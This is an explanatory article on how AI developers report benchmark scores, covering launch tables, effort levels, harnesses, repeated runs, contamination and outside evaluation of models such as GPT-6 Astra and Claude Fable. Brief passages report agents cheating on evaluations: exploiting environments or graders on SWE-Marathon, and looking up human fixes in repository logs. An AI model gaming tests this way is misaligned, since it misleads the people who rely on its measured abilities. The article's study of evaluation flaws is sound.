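# How AI developers report benchmark results: scores, costs, repeated runs and outside evaluation

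## What does a launch announcement report?

A launch announcement is the web page where an AI developer presents a new model. It usually describes the model, gives its price, and lists its scores on a range of benchmarks alongside those of rival models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of grading. According to NIST, the US standards agency, benchmarks commonly consist of tasks that correspond to real-world problems and automatic grading functions that let evaluators test models at scale.

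In the simplest benchmarks, a model reads a question and gives an answer. An agentic benchmark sets tasks that take many steps and require tools such as a terminal, a browser or a code editor, for example repairing a bug in a large software project. A language model only produces text, so separate software, called a harness, has to give it the task, run the commands it writes, return the results and stop it at a time limit. Programmers use harnesses such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code for ordinary work, and evaluators also use them for tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together, so the score reflects both.

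Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word, and developers charge customers by the million tokens. Many new models have an effort level, a setting (typically low, medium, high or max) that controls how much the model reasons before and between its actions. Higher effort usually uses more tokens and so costs more. A run is one independent attempt at the whole benchmark. The same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so careful evaluators average the scores from several runs. Anthropic calls one attempt at one task a "trial", so five trials of every task are equivalent to five runs.

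Developers of a major model also publish a system card, a longer technical document that covers safety tests and often explains how they measured the scores.

### The parts of the page

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page that introduced the company's new model in September 2026, is a typical launch announcement. It opens by calling the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and gives a few selected results: 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can handle unfamiliar environments; and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether it can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A long middle section covers computer use, office work, coding, science, cybersecurity and alignment, with demonstrations and customer quotations. The full results tables come near the end, followed by the footnotes.

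The quotations rarely contain anything a reader could check. John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street praises Astra's results on the firm's internal coding benchmarks but gives no score. Alex Mashrabov of Higgsfield AI reports "up to 20% fewer tokens" than other models but doesn't name them.

The nine tables, one for each field, are more useful. They have forty rows in total and six columns, for Astra, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, three of Anthropic's Claude models, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Many cells hold only a dash. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a score in eight rows, and Claude Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's newest model, has one in 17. Astra beats Fable 5.1 in 15 of those 17. To its credit, OpenAI also printed the two results where Astra lost, which were Humanity's Last Exam with tools (57.2% against Fable 5.1's 65.0%) and an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (61.2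 against 65.7).

A dash marks a missing score, though it is easy to misread as a failure. OpenAI left out Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on three biology and chemistry tests because the models refuse most of the questions. Fable 5.1 also got a dash on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model had reported a score of 77.9% two days before the Astra launch, higher than Astra's 72.6%. Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and their grading, and OpenAI accepted only Claude scores obtained under the official settings. OpenAI gives no reason for most of the other dashes.

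Explanations of this kind are in the 17 footnotes, so someone who reads only the tables would miss them. In one footnote, OpenAI discloses that the "Fable" scores on two benchmarks come from Claude Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. In another, it says that it tested the Claude models on a health benchmark itself instead of copying Anthropic's figures.

### One row, read closely

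In the coding table's "FrontierCode 1.1 Main (score)" row, Claude Fable 5 has 53.5%, Claude Opus 5 has 53.4% and Astra has 53.3%. Fable 5.1 follows with 50.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol with 47.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 43.6%. Taken at face value, these scores put Astra third, 0.2 percentage points behind first place.

To interpret that, a reader needs to know the task set and its version, the grading method, the harness, the effort level, the number of runs, who ran each model, and what the attempts cost. The launch page gives only some of this. Much of the rest comes from Cognition, which owns the benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described the original version in June, and Cognition's *GPT-6 Astra is now available in Devin* (2026) appeared on the day of the Astra launch. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes Cognition's results, summarizes the revised version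 in *FrontierCode 1.1*.

| What a reader must know | On OpenAI's launch page | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Task set and version | Name, version number and subset | Epoch AI: the 100 hardest of 150 tasks |
| Grading | The word "score" | Lu and colleagues: hidden tests and a weighted list of quality criteria |
| Harness | No name; one added instruction | Epoch AI: differs by model, recorded in its data file |
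| Effort level | Best result at any level | Anthropic: xhigh for Fable 5, medium for Fable 5.1 |
| Number of runs | Nothing | Epoch AI: average of five |
| Who ran each model | A general note on GPT models; nothing on rivals in this row | No full answer |
| Cost per task | Price per million tokens only | Cognition: a comparison on the 150-task set |

Astra's 53.3% is its average score, not the percentage of tasks it solved. Lu and colleagues define the two measures separately. A solution passes if it meets every requirement that the project's maintainers would insist on before accepting it. A passing solution's score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets, and a solution that does not pass scores zero. Since a passing solution can earn at most full marks, the average score cannot exceed the pass rate. Astra must therefore have passed at least 53.3% of its attempts, and perhaps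 many more.

The version number also matters, because Cognition revised the benchmark between June and September. Version 1.1, for instance, gives zero to runs in which a model made unfair use of the internet. The best model on the Main set in June was Claude Opus 4.8, with 34.3%, but the difference between that score and September's 53.3% is not a reliable measure of progress. Cognition's public leaderboard now shows a third set of scores because, as Epoch AI notes, it has moved to version 2.0.

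OpenAI states under its tables that the scores are "the maximum at any effort". Cognition follows the same rule, testing a model at every effort level and reporting the best score. The row therefore compares each model at the level where it scored highest. For Fable 5 that was xhigh, one step below max. For Fable 5.1 it was medium, because its score falls at higher levels, where Anthropic says it makes more small changes that nobody asked for. OpenAI does not give Astra's level, which a buyer would want to know because it has a large effect on cost.

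The order of the top three means little given the number of runs. Five runs of 100 tasks make 500 attempts, so each attempt can move the average by at most 0.2 points, which is the entire gap between Astra and Fable 5. If both scores rest on five runs, a single solution going from full marks to zero would account for that gap, so it is sensible to treat the two as tied.

It is harder to establish who did the testing. OpenAI writes that it ran "GPT evaluations" in its research environment or through its API, the interface through which outside software calls the model. Cognition keeps the tasks private but has opened the evaluation to model developers, so OpenAI could have run the test itself or left some of the work to Cognition. Either way, the two companies' figures agree. On the larger set of 150 tasks, called Extended, Cognition puts Astra within 0.4 points of Fable 5, and the gap in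 OpenAI's table is also 0.4 points. The Fable figures also match Anthropic's to the decimal.

Whoever ran the test gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid needless test files and unrelated cleanup and to follow the project's conventions, all of which FrontierCode rewards. OpenAI reproduces the instruction in a footnote and says that it resembles one in its Codex product and that the wording was not tuned for the test. Anthropic tried a similar instruction on Fable 5.1 and found that it reduced unrequested edits, but published the score obtained without it.

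Cognition also has a commercial interest, since it sells Devin, a coding agent, and offered Astra in it from launch day. Silas Alberti, who co-wrote FrontierCode, appears on OpenAI's page as a satisfied customer. None of this makes the scores wrong, and an Anthropic model took first place on this benchmark.

The only cost information on the launch page is the price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Fable 5 went on sale in June at the same prices, but Cognition found that Astra cost 64% less per attempt, on average, on the Extended set. Because the prices are equal, most of that difference must come from how many tokens each model used and how many of them qualified for a discount. Cognition's post has no matching figure for the Main set, the one in the row above.

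### What goes into the system card

Anthropic's launch page for Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, showed a single benchmark table, as an image, and argued for the model mostly in prose. Stripe, the payments company, reported that the model took a day to make a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team over two months. Anthropic also wrote that Fable 5 scored highest among frontier models on FrontierCode "even at medium effort", but gave no figure in that sentence. The page refers readers to the system card for the detailed tests.

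The cards are long, and the one for Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages, with the chapter on capabilities starting after page 160. In that chapter, Anthropic describes the standard configuration it uses unless it notes an exception under a particular benchmark: max effort, default sampling settings, and an average over five trials. The entry for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that a model performs through a command line, shows how much a developer can disclose in a paragraph. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% over 15 trials of each task, 990 in total, with Claude Code as the harness and effort at maximum. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the average over unlimited trials, was between 1.6 and 2 points. Anthropic also compares its own results with the benchmark's public leaderboard. It measured 42.0% for Fable 5, while the leaderboard and OpenAI's table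 both list 44.5%.

Even this card's FrontierCode entry does not specify a harness, though it covers the tasks, the grading, the effort level and the cost relative to earlier Claude models. For other companies' models, Anthropic generally takes figures from their publications or from public leaderboards, and sometimes runs the tests itself.

Unlike the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is organised around the company's safety work: harmful requests, attempts to trick the model, false statements, alignment, and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. It overlaps with the launch tables in places. Astra's score on HealthBench Professional, a test of help for clinicians, is 63.4% on the launch page and 64.7% in the system card. The likely explanation is in the card's change log, which records that OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench values on 22 September, nearly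 three weeks after the launch, because it had misconfigured the earlier test.

Figures from outside firms can also change. OpenAI's launch table showed Astra 4.5 points behind Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that the two models were level and that Astra cost about 40% as much per task. A launch table records the figures a company had that day, so anyone citing it later should check whether they are still current.

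### Who relies on the numbers

Companies that buy access to models are the most obvious audience for published scores. Anthropic advises them to build their own tests, and argues that teams with such tests can move to a new model in days while others spend weeks checking it. A team without its own tests would naturally start with published scores. Lu and colleagues present FrontierCode as a guide for developers, enterprises and researchers, and Epoch AI reuses the results from the company's leaderboard as research data.

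Market analysts pass the figures on to investors and corporate buyers, often within hours. The day after the launch, Patience (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that Astra topped most of OpenAI's comparisons with Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. That is correct for the rows in which those models have scores, but it leaves out the 23 rows in which Fable 5.1 has none.

Governments also use benchmarks and run evaluations. NIST is concerned with whether a score measures what the benchmark's makers intended. An agent that can write and run code, or reach the internet, has many ways to pass without doing the task, and evaluators have caught models cheating.

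## Which coding and agentic benchmarks are reported, and what do they measure?

Four coding and agentic benchmarks recur in the launches of 2026. SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode test programming, and OSWorld tests the use of desktop software. A score measures what a benchmark's makers intended only if the tasks resemble the work they are meant to represent and the grader can tell good answers from bad ones. The benchmarks differ in how much information the model gets beforehand about the grading and in how much of its work the grader examines.

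### SWE-bench

SWE-bench is built from past fixes to real software projects. Programmers usually keep a project's code in a shared repository, where users report faults as "issues". Anyone can propose a fix by submitting a pull request, which the project's maintainers either merge into the code or reject.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, works. Each task is based on an issue that maintainers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. Software then applies the change and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The other passes both before and after a correct fix, so it catches changes that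 break something else. The model solves the task only if every test passes, with no partial credit and no credit for code quality.

The tests were written for the original pull request to check one particular repair, so they may reject other correct repairs. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

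*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) applies the same method to larger jobs, using 1,865 problems from 41 repositories of business applications and developer tools. Many require changes across several files and could take a professional hours or days. The problems are divided into a public set, a held-out set and a commercial set of proprietary code. Scale AI, where Deng and Da worked, keeps the last two private. At the benchmark's release in September 2025, the widely used models they tested all scored below 45%.

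### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can produce a working result using a command line. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* credits the benchmark to the Laude Institute and lists 66 tasks in version 4.1.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reprints part of one task, in which the model must write a faster replacement for a section of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The instructions list what the replacement must cover and what it can omit, and they describe the hidden grader. The grader runs two checks, and a solution must pass both. It first compares the replacement with NetworkX on many kinds of network, including empty ones. It then times both on pairs of random 300-node networks, where the replacement must be at least 5,000 times faster on average.

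Cognition calls Terminal-Bench a great test of "pure model intelligence" but objects that tasks like its example leave the model nothing to infer. Cognition owns a competing benchmark and chose the example, so its description is not neutral. Its objection is still fair for this task, because few customers write instructions that precise, and a high score is weak evidence of how a model handles vague ones.

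### FrontierCode

FrontierCode is instead based on the idea that a model should work out what the maintainers want. For the original version, Lu and colleagues recruited more than 20 maintainers, who wrote 150 tasks for 36 repositories and spent over 40 hours on each task. The prompt contains a description about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, along with the project's ordinary guidelines on testing, formatting and style.

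The grader then checks the submission against the maintainer's criteria. Hidden tests check whether the code behaves correctly, and automatic commands check that it builds and follows the formatting rules. Another check limits which files the model may change and how many lines it may add. The grader also runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail if they detect the fault. A language model judges the quality of the change. When a task has many valid solutions, a tool called mutagent uses a language model to adapt the hidden tests to the names and wording in the submission.

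One task shows how strict this can be. The model must add a function for printing warnings to a C++ project and use it wherever the program prints a warning. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. A user would see the same text, but the solution scores zero under the maintainer's criteria because the warning would split in two if someone later changed where the function sends its output. A SWE-bench test that checked only the printed text would have accepted the solution. Programmers could reasonably disagree about whether the flaw deserves a zero, and any benchmark of code quality has to make such judgments.

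Because the criteria are partly subjective, Lu and colleagues describe several checks on them. Each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid but unusual one to see whether the grader wrongly rejects it. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to test the scale. Cognition's main evidence that this works is its own measurement, which it describes inconsistently. In its summary, Cognition claims an 81% lower rate of false positives (bad solutions accepted) than SWE-bench Pro, but further down it uses the same figure for all grading errors, in comparison with "other leading benchmarks".

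### OSWorld

OSWorld tests how well a model can operate a virtual computer. The original 2024 version has 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as browsers, spreadsheets and image editors. The model receives an instruction and a view of the screen, usually a screenshot, and responds with mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes until it signals that the task is finished. A script written for that task then checks the final state of the machine, for example by opening a saved spreadsheet and checking particular cells. As in Terminal-Bench, the steps the model took to reach that state don't affect the score.

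Developers have since moved to a revision called OSWorld-Verified and then to OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra labels the benchmark "OSWorld 2.0 (v2026.08.08, offline set, partial score)", and each part of that label affects the result. The version number identifies a dated edition of the benchmark. The offline set contains only the tasks that work without internet access, which probably makes the test easier to repeat, since live websites change. A partial score gives some credit for unfinished work, so Astra's score of 72.6% does not mean that it completed 72.6% of the tasks.

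### Recent scores

R&D World (2026) compiled the June figures below from documents published by Anthropic and OpenAI. The September figures are from OpenAI's launch table, and the November figures are from *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026).

| Benchmark and version | Launch | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 95.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 88.6% |
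| SWE-bench Pro | June 2026 | Fable 5 80.0%, Opus 4.8 69.2%, GPT-5.5 58.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | June 2026 | Fable 5 84.3%, GPT-5.5 83.4%, Opus 4.8 82.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra 57.9%, Fable 5.1 55.8%, Fable 5 44.5% |
| OSWorld-Verified | June 2026 | Fable 5 85.0%, Opus 4.8 83.4%, GPT-5.5 78.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline set | September 2026 | Astra 72.6%, Claude Opus 5 70.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7% |
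| FrontierCode 2.0 | November 2026 | Fable 5.2 49.1%, Astra 42.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1% |

A benchmark's name is close to useless without its version or subset. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on one edition of Terminal-Bench and 44.5% on another. On FrontierCode, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported 29.3% for the model in June, while OpenAI's table listed 53.5% in September. Most of that difference must come from the choice of tasks. The Decoder also reported 13.4% for Opus 4.8, which matches the score Lu and colleagues report for that model on Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks. OpenAI used the larger Main set and version 1.1.

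### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

In the six months to early 2026, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI audited the benchmark to find out whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by the benchmark itself. In February it published the audit, stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same.

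The auditors examined the 138 of the 500 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and a further team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of those, the tests required implementation details that a correct repair did not need. In another 26, the tests covered functions that the task description did not mention. The remaining seven had other faults.

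A task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, has the more common fault. The issue reports that a diagram tool ignores a certain kind of annotation. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer created but the issue doesn't mention. A model that fixes the problem without creating a function of that name fails before the tests start. A task from the mathematics library SymPy has the other fault. The original pull request fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

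The other reason was contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's problems or answers during training. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its problems come from popular public repositories, which many AI developers train on. OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

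To see whether other models had the same advantage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the tasks. GPT-5 had each task's description, original human repair and tests, and could use up to 15 turns to get a model to reveal what it knew about them. Another model judged how much new detail each reply contained, and a further check of the strongest cases made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could recite at least some of the material. Gemini produced details of a task's description and repair, including line numbers, when given only the task's identifier. Claude repeated a comment from the original code word for word.

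The audit gives convincing evidence that both problems exist, but weaker evidence of their size. OpenAI published examples of memorised tasks but no count, so nobody can say how many points of a score come from memory. The 59.4% figure covers only the problems that o3 found hard, not the other 362. Choosing problems that a model fails helps to find tests that reject correct work, but is likely to miss tests that accept bad work. Such tests also exist. Lu and colleagues cite experiments by METR, an evaluation group, in which high-scoring models often wrote changes that human maintainers would not have accepted.

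Anthropic nevertheless reported a SWE-bench Verified score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June, four months after the audit. That score is surprising given OpenAI's findings, because the 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. Even if all of Fable 5's roughly 25 failures were on faulty problems, it must have passed around 57 problems that OpenAI said were extremely difficult or impossible because of their faults. The model may have remembered the repairs or become good at guessing what the original programmers would do, or the auditors may have judged some faults too harshly, but the score alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

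SWE-bench Verified isn't a good measure of progress either. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are 6.4 points apart, or 32 problems, and the benchmark has more than enough faulty problems to account for the whole gap. It does allow comparison with older models, which may be why Anthropic kept it in the system card alongside SWE-bench Pro and two other variants. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

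### Attempts at repair

The simplest way to avoid contamination is to keep the tasks secret, as Cognition does with FrontierCode and Scale AI does with two of the three sets in SWE-bench Pro. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built entirely on code that the firm licensed from companies and that has never been on the public internet. Such code is hard to obtain, and Real-SWE has only ten tasks. Specific Labs scored 640 attempts by eight combinations of model and harness, an average of eight attempts per task for each combination. The top score, 38.8% for Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, therefore represents about 31 successes in 80 attempts at the same ten tasks.

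OpenAI's recommendation that developers report SWE-bench Pro only partly addressed contamination. OpenAI had been reporting results on the benchmark's public set. When it used its interrogation method on that set, it found memorised material there too, although cases were rarer and no model could recite a complete repair. Public tasks are likely to become more contaminated as later models train on newer copies of the internet.

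Keeping a benchmark private also makes its flaws harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because anyone can read its problems and tests. Nobody outside Cognition and its contributors can do the same for the full FrontierCode, so a test as unfair as the one from Pylint could go unnoticed there. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes a rule that would help, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Benchmark owners would publish audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, leak checks, and a second score on a cleaned subset of tasks. They could do most of this without releasing the tasks. Readers would still have to trust the owner's account of a private set, but they would have specific claims to question.

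Some answers leak through the test environment instead of the training data. A code repository normally includes a log of past changes, and if the copy on the test machine also includes later changes, an agent can look up the human fix. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the technical report on a scientific AI model, describes a change to SWE-bench Pro's official test image that stopped agents from finding answers in this log. Longer tasks seem to give agents more opportunities for such shortcuts. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) introduces 20 tasks on which an average attempt uses 27.2 million tokens. In 13.8% of attempts, agents tried to exploit the environment or the grader, even though the benchmark's makers had reviewed both for ways to cheat.

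Owners also replace their benchmarks, now quickly. Cognition launched FrontierCode in June and had reached version 2.0 by late October. The new tasks come from 55% more repositories and have 43% more criteria that a solution must meet to pass. Their reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. In 80% of the tasks, up from 60%, the reference solution differs from the change that the project adopted. Cognition presents this as quality control, but it should also make memorization less useful, since the grader may reject the project's original fix.

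Cognition published the scores of eight models on both versions. The gap between the best and worst models widened from 10.7 points on version 1.1 to 27.8 on version 2.0, so the harder tasks separate models better. The ranking also changed. For example, the model SWE-2 fell from third place on version 1.1, with 50.0%, to sixth on version 2.0, with 23.9%.

### Who chooses the rows?

Developers choose which benchmarks appear in their launch tables, usually after they know the results. In February, OpenAI recommended that the whole industry report SWE-bench Pro, but its September table for GPT-6 Astra has no SWE-bench row of any kind, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. The benchmark may have seemed out of date by then, since Fable 5 had scored 80.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also trailed Fable 5 on it by more than 21 points. The omission isn't evidence that GPT-6 Astra scored badly, but it leaves readers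 without a SWE-bench Pro comparison between that model and others.

Nine of the forty rows in OpenAI's table are also unpublished internal tests that nobody else can run. Eight are labelled "internal", including design tasks, data science tasks and database migrations. OpenAI describes the ninth, a new edition of the security test ExploitBench, as internal in the page's text. Astra is first in all nine, but in five of them the only other model is its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the other 31 rows, Astra is behind another model in five and tied with another model in one.

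Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Franzen reports that one of the two models led on 13 of the 15 lines in Anthropic's comparison. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led on a business automation test, by 53.9% to 51.4%. Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 led on the remaining line, one of two ways of scoring a test of office work. Several lines had no score for Carbon.

The tally also combines two products, Fable and its less restricted version, Mythos. Organisations must apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Franzen reports that Mythos led the cybersecurity and protein-design results, so customers who buy Fable do not get the model that led them. Anthropic also acknowledges in its system card that the developers did not use the same tasks on one of the security tests.

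OpenAI's model came first in almost every row of OpenAI's table, and Anthropic's models came first in almost every row of Anthropic's table two months later. This is partly because a new model should usually beat older ones. But the number of wins also depends on which rows the company chose to include, and it is a poor summary of either launch.

Internal tests still have advantages, because a company that writes its own tasks can keep them out of its training data and base them on what its customers do. The new edition of ExploitBench is the best example. OpenAI was worried that its models had read about the old security flaws in the public version, so it assembled 20 serious ones from the previous three months, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100% on the public test and 39.0% on the new one, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Memory may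 not explain the whole drop. OpenAI warns that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, and it attributes Sol's 5.5% to a limit on the number of turns, since the model reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Even so, the private test showed that Astra had room to improve in this field, which its perfect score on the public test could not show.

OpenAI explains most of the internal tests it reports in far less detail. For the design, data science and database tasks, it gives a name and a percentage but not the number of tasks, an example or a description of the grader. Readers can't tell whether the tests are fair to other companies' models, or whether OpenAI's researchers watched these scores while developing Astra. OpenAI was also free to leave out any internal tests on which Astra did badly.

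Readers can partly check an internal result by comparing it with outside tests in the same field. Astra leads Fable 5 by 13.6 points on the internal database migrations. Its lead is 13.4 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but only 4.2 on DeepSWE v1.1, another coding benchmark, and Fable 5 is very slightly ahead on the main FrontierCode set. The internal figure is believable, but it is at the favourable end of the outside results, so it would be unwise to choose a model based on it.

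## How much do the harness and settings change a score?

Two companies that use the same tasks and grader can still give their models different tests, because each chooses its own harness, instructions, limits and computers. These choices usually change a score by a few points. On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, however, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% depending on two settings.

### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

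ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes benchmarks. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses one action per turn, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. It isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by experiment. To score each level, the foundation divides the human baseline's number of actions by the model's and squares the result, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%.

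A player who forgets earlier experiments will repeat them, which lowers the score under this scoring rule. A language model keeps nothing between requests except what the harness or the developer's API passes back to it, so how they handle old text matters a great deal here. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses that handle it differently.

One difference between the harnesses is whether they keep the model's private reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. The Standard harness discards this text after every action and keeps only the visible reply, so the model has to write any plan it will need later into that reply. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning from one turn to the next.

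The other difference concerns long games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 screens fit. The Provider Adapter instead uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

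ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at six effort levels, using games that it does not publish.

| Effort level | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at max effort. Changing the effort level moved its score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but only about three in the Provider Adapter, where scores were already near the maximum. A test of effort levels could therefore find that effort matters a lot or hardly at all, depending on the harness.

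The 99.9% run cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 spent on the 62.7% run. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times faster. A model that keeps its reasoning doesn't have to work out the game again before every move.

OpenAI had already seen the same effect in its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so the settings narrowed Sol's gap to that average from about 35 percentage points to about 10.

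### Which score is the fair one?

The argument for the Standard harness is that it gives every model the same minimal interface, which makes it easier to attribute differences in score to the models. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

The foundation also distrusted elaborate harnesses because of a test it ran before the benchmark's release. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the public games, then tried those harnesses on the whole public set. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one in a variant of one game, but 0.0% both ways in another game. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that a specially engineered harness can contain its makers' knowledge of particular games, and that the resulting success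 does not transfer to new games.

OpenAI replies that its models learn during training to use their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and Codex both retain it. On this view, the Standard harness tests the models without something that users of those products always have. OpenAI recommends that anyone comparing models rely on tests with its preferred settings. This advice favours OpenAI, but the reasoning is sound, because human players also remember what they were thinking one move earlier.

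ARC Prize largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He considered general API settings fair if every customer can use them and testers report the settings and the cost. Retained reasoning and compaction meet that standard. They also raised Astra's score on unpublished games, where a harness with hints about the public games should have helped little.

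The 99.9% score is a fair measure of whether Astra can play these games, but it shouldn't be compared with scores from the Standard harness. OpenAI's launch table makes that comparison anyway, listing 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in the same row. A footnote discloses that Astra's harness changed two settings, but it doesn't name them or mention that the other two models ran without OpenAI's harness. The page also quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, saying that Astra effectively reached human parity. He was referring to ARC Prize's finding that Astra, run in the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

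TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison, and says that TNW's own launch coverage had used 99.9% against 7.8%. On the corrected figures, Astra still scored about eight times as high as Sol. ARC Prize had little time to test Opus 5 and, as its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes, ran the model on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort. The closer comparison for Opus 5 is therefore Astra's score at high effort in the Standard harness, which was 54.8%. Even that comparison is rough, because two companies' "high" settings may not involve similar amounts of reasoning.

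The published figure also depended on which effort level OpenAI chose. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that a draft of the launch page sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3. That is ARC Prize's Provider Adapter result at max effort. OpenAI probably replaced it with the better result at high effort, in line with its practice of reporting the highest score at any effort level.

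### Instructions and limits

The footnotes to OpenAI's launch page contain smaller cases. On FrontierCode, for example, Astra received an extra instruction in a developer message, which the model reads before the task. Codex users get comparable guidance automatically, but a company that calls the model through the API would have to write its own. OpenAI published no score without the message, so its effect is unknown. Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by only 2.4 points on the Main set, so even a modest effect could account for the lead.

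Limits on the length of an attempt can matter more. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on OpenAI's internal edition of ExploitBench with a limit of 300 turns, where a turn is one exchange between the model and its tools. It scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. The test has only 20 tasks, so this is the difference between solving about one task and solving about two.

The first version of OpenAI's page gave Sol's score as 5.5%, and later versions gave 11.5%. OpenAI then told Forlini that it was considering a return to 5.5%, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that Sol's customers could not buy. The table now shows 5.5% again. If the reasoning level changed as well as the limit, the limit alone may not explain the six-point difference. The choice of score also affects how large Astra's progress looks, because Astra's 39.0% is about seven times Sol's lower score but little more than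 three times the higher one.

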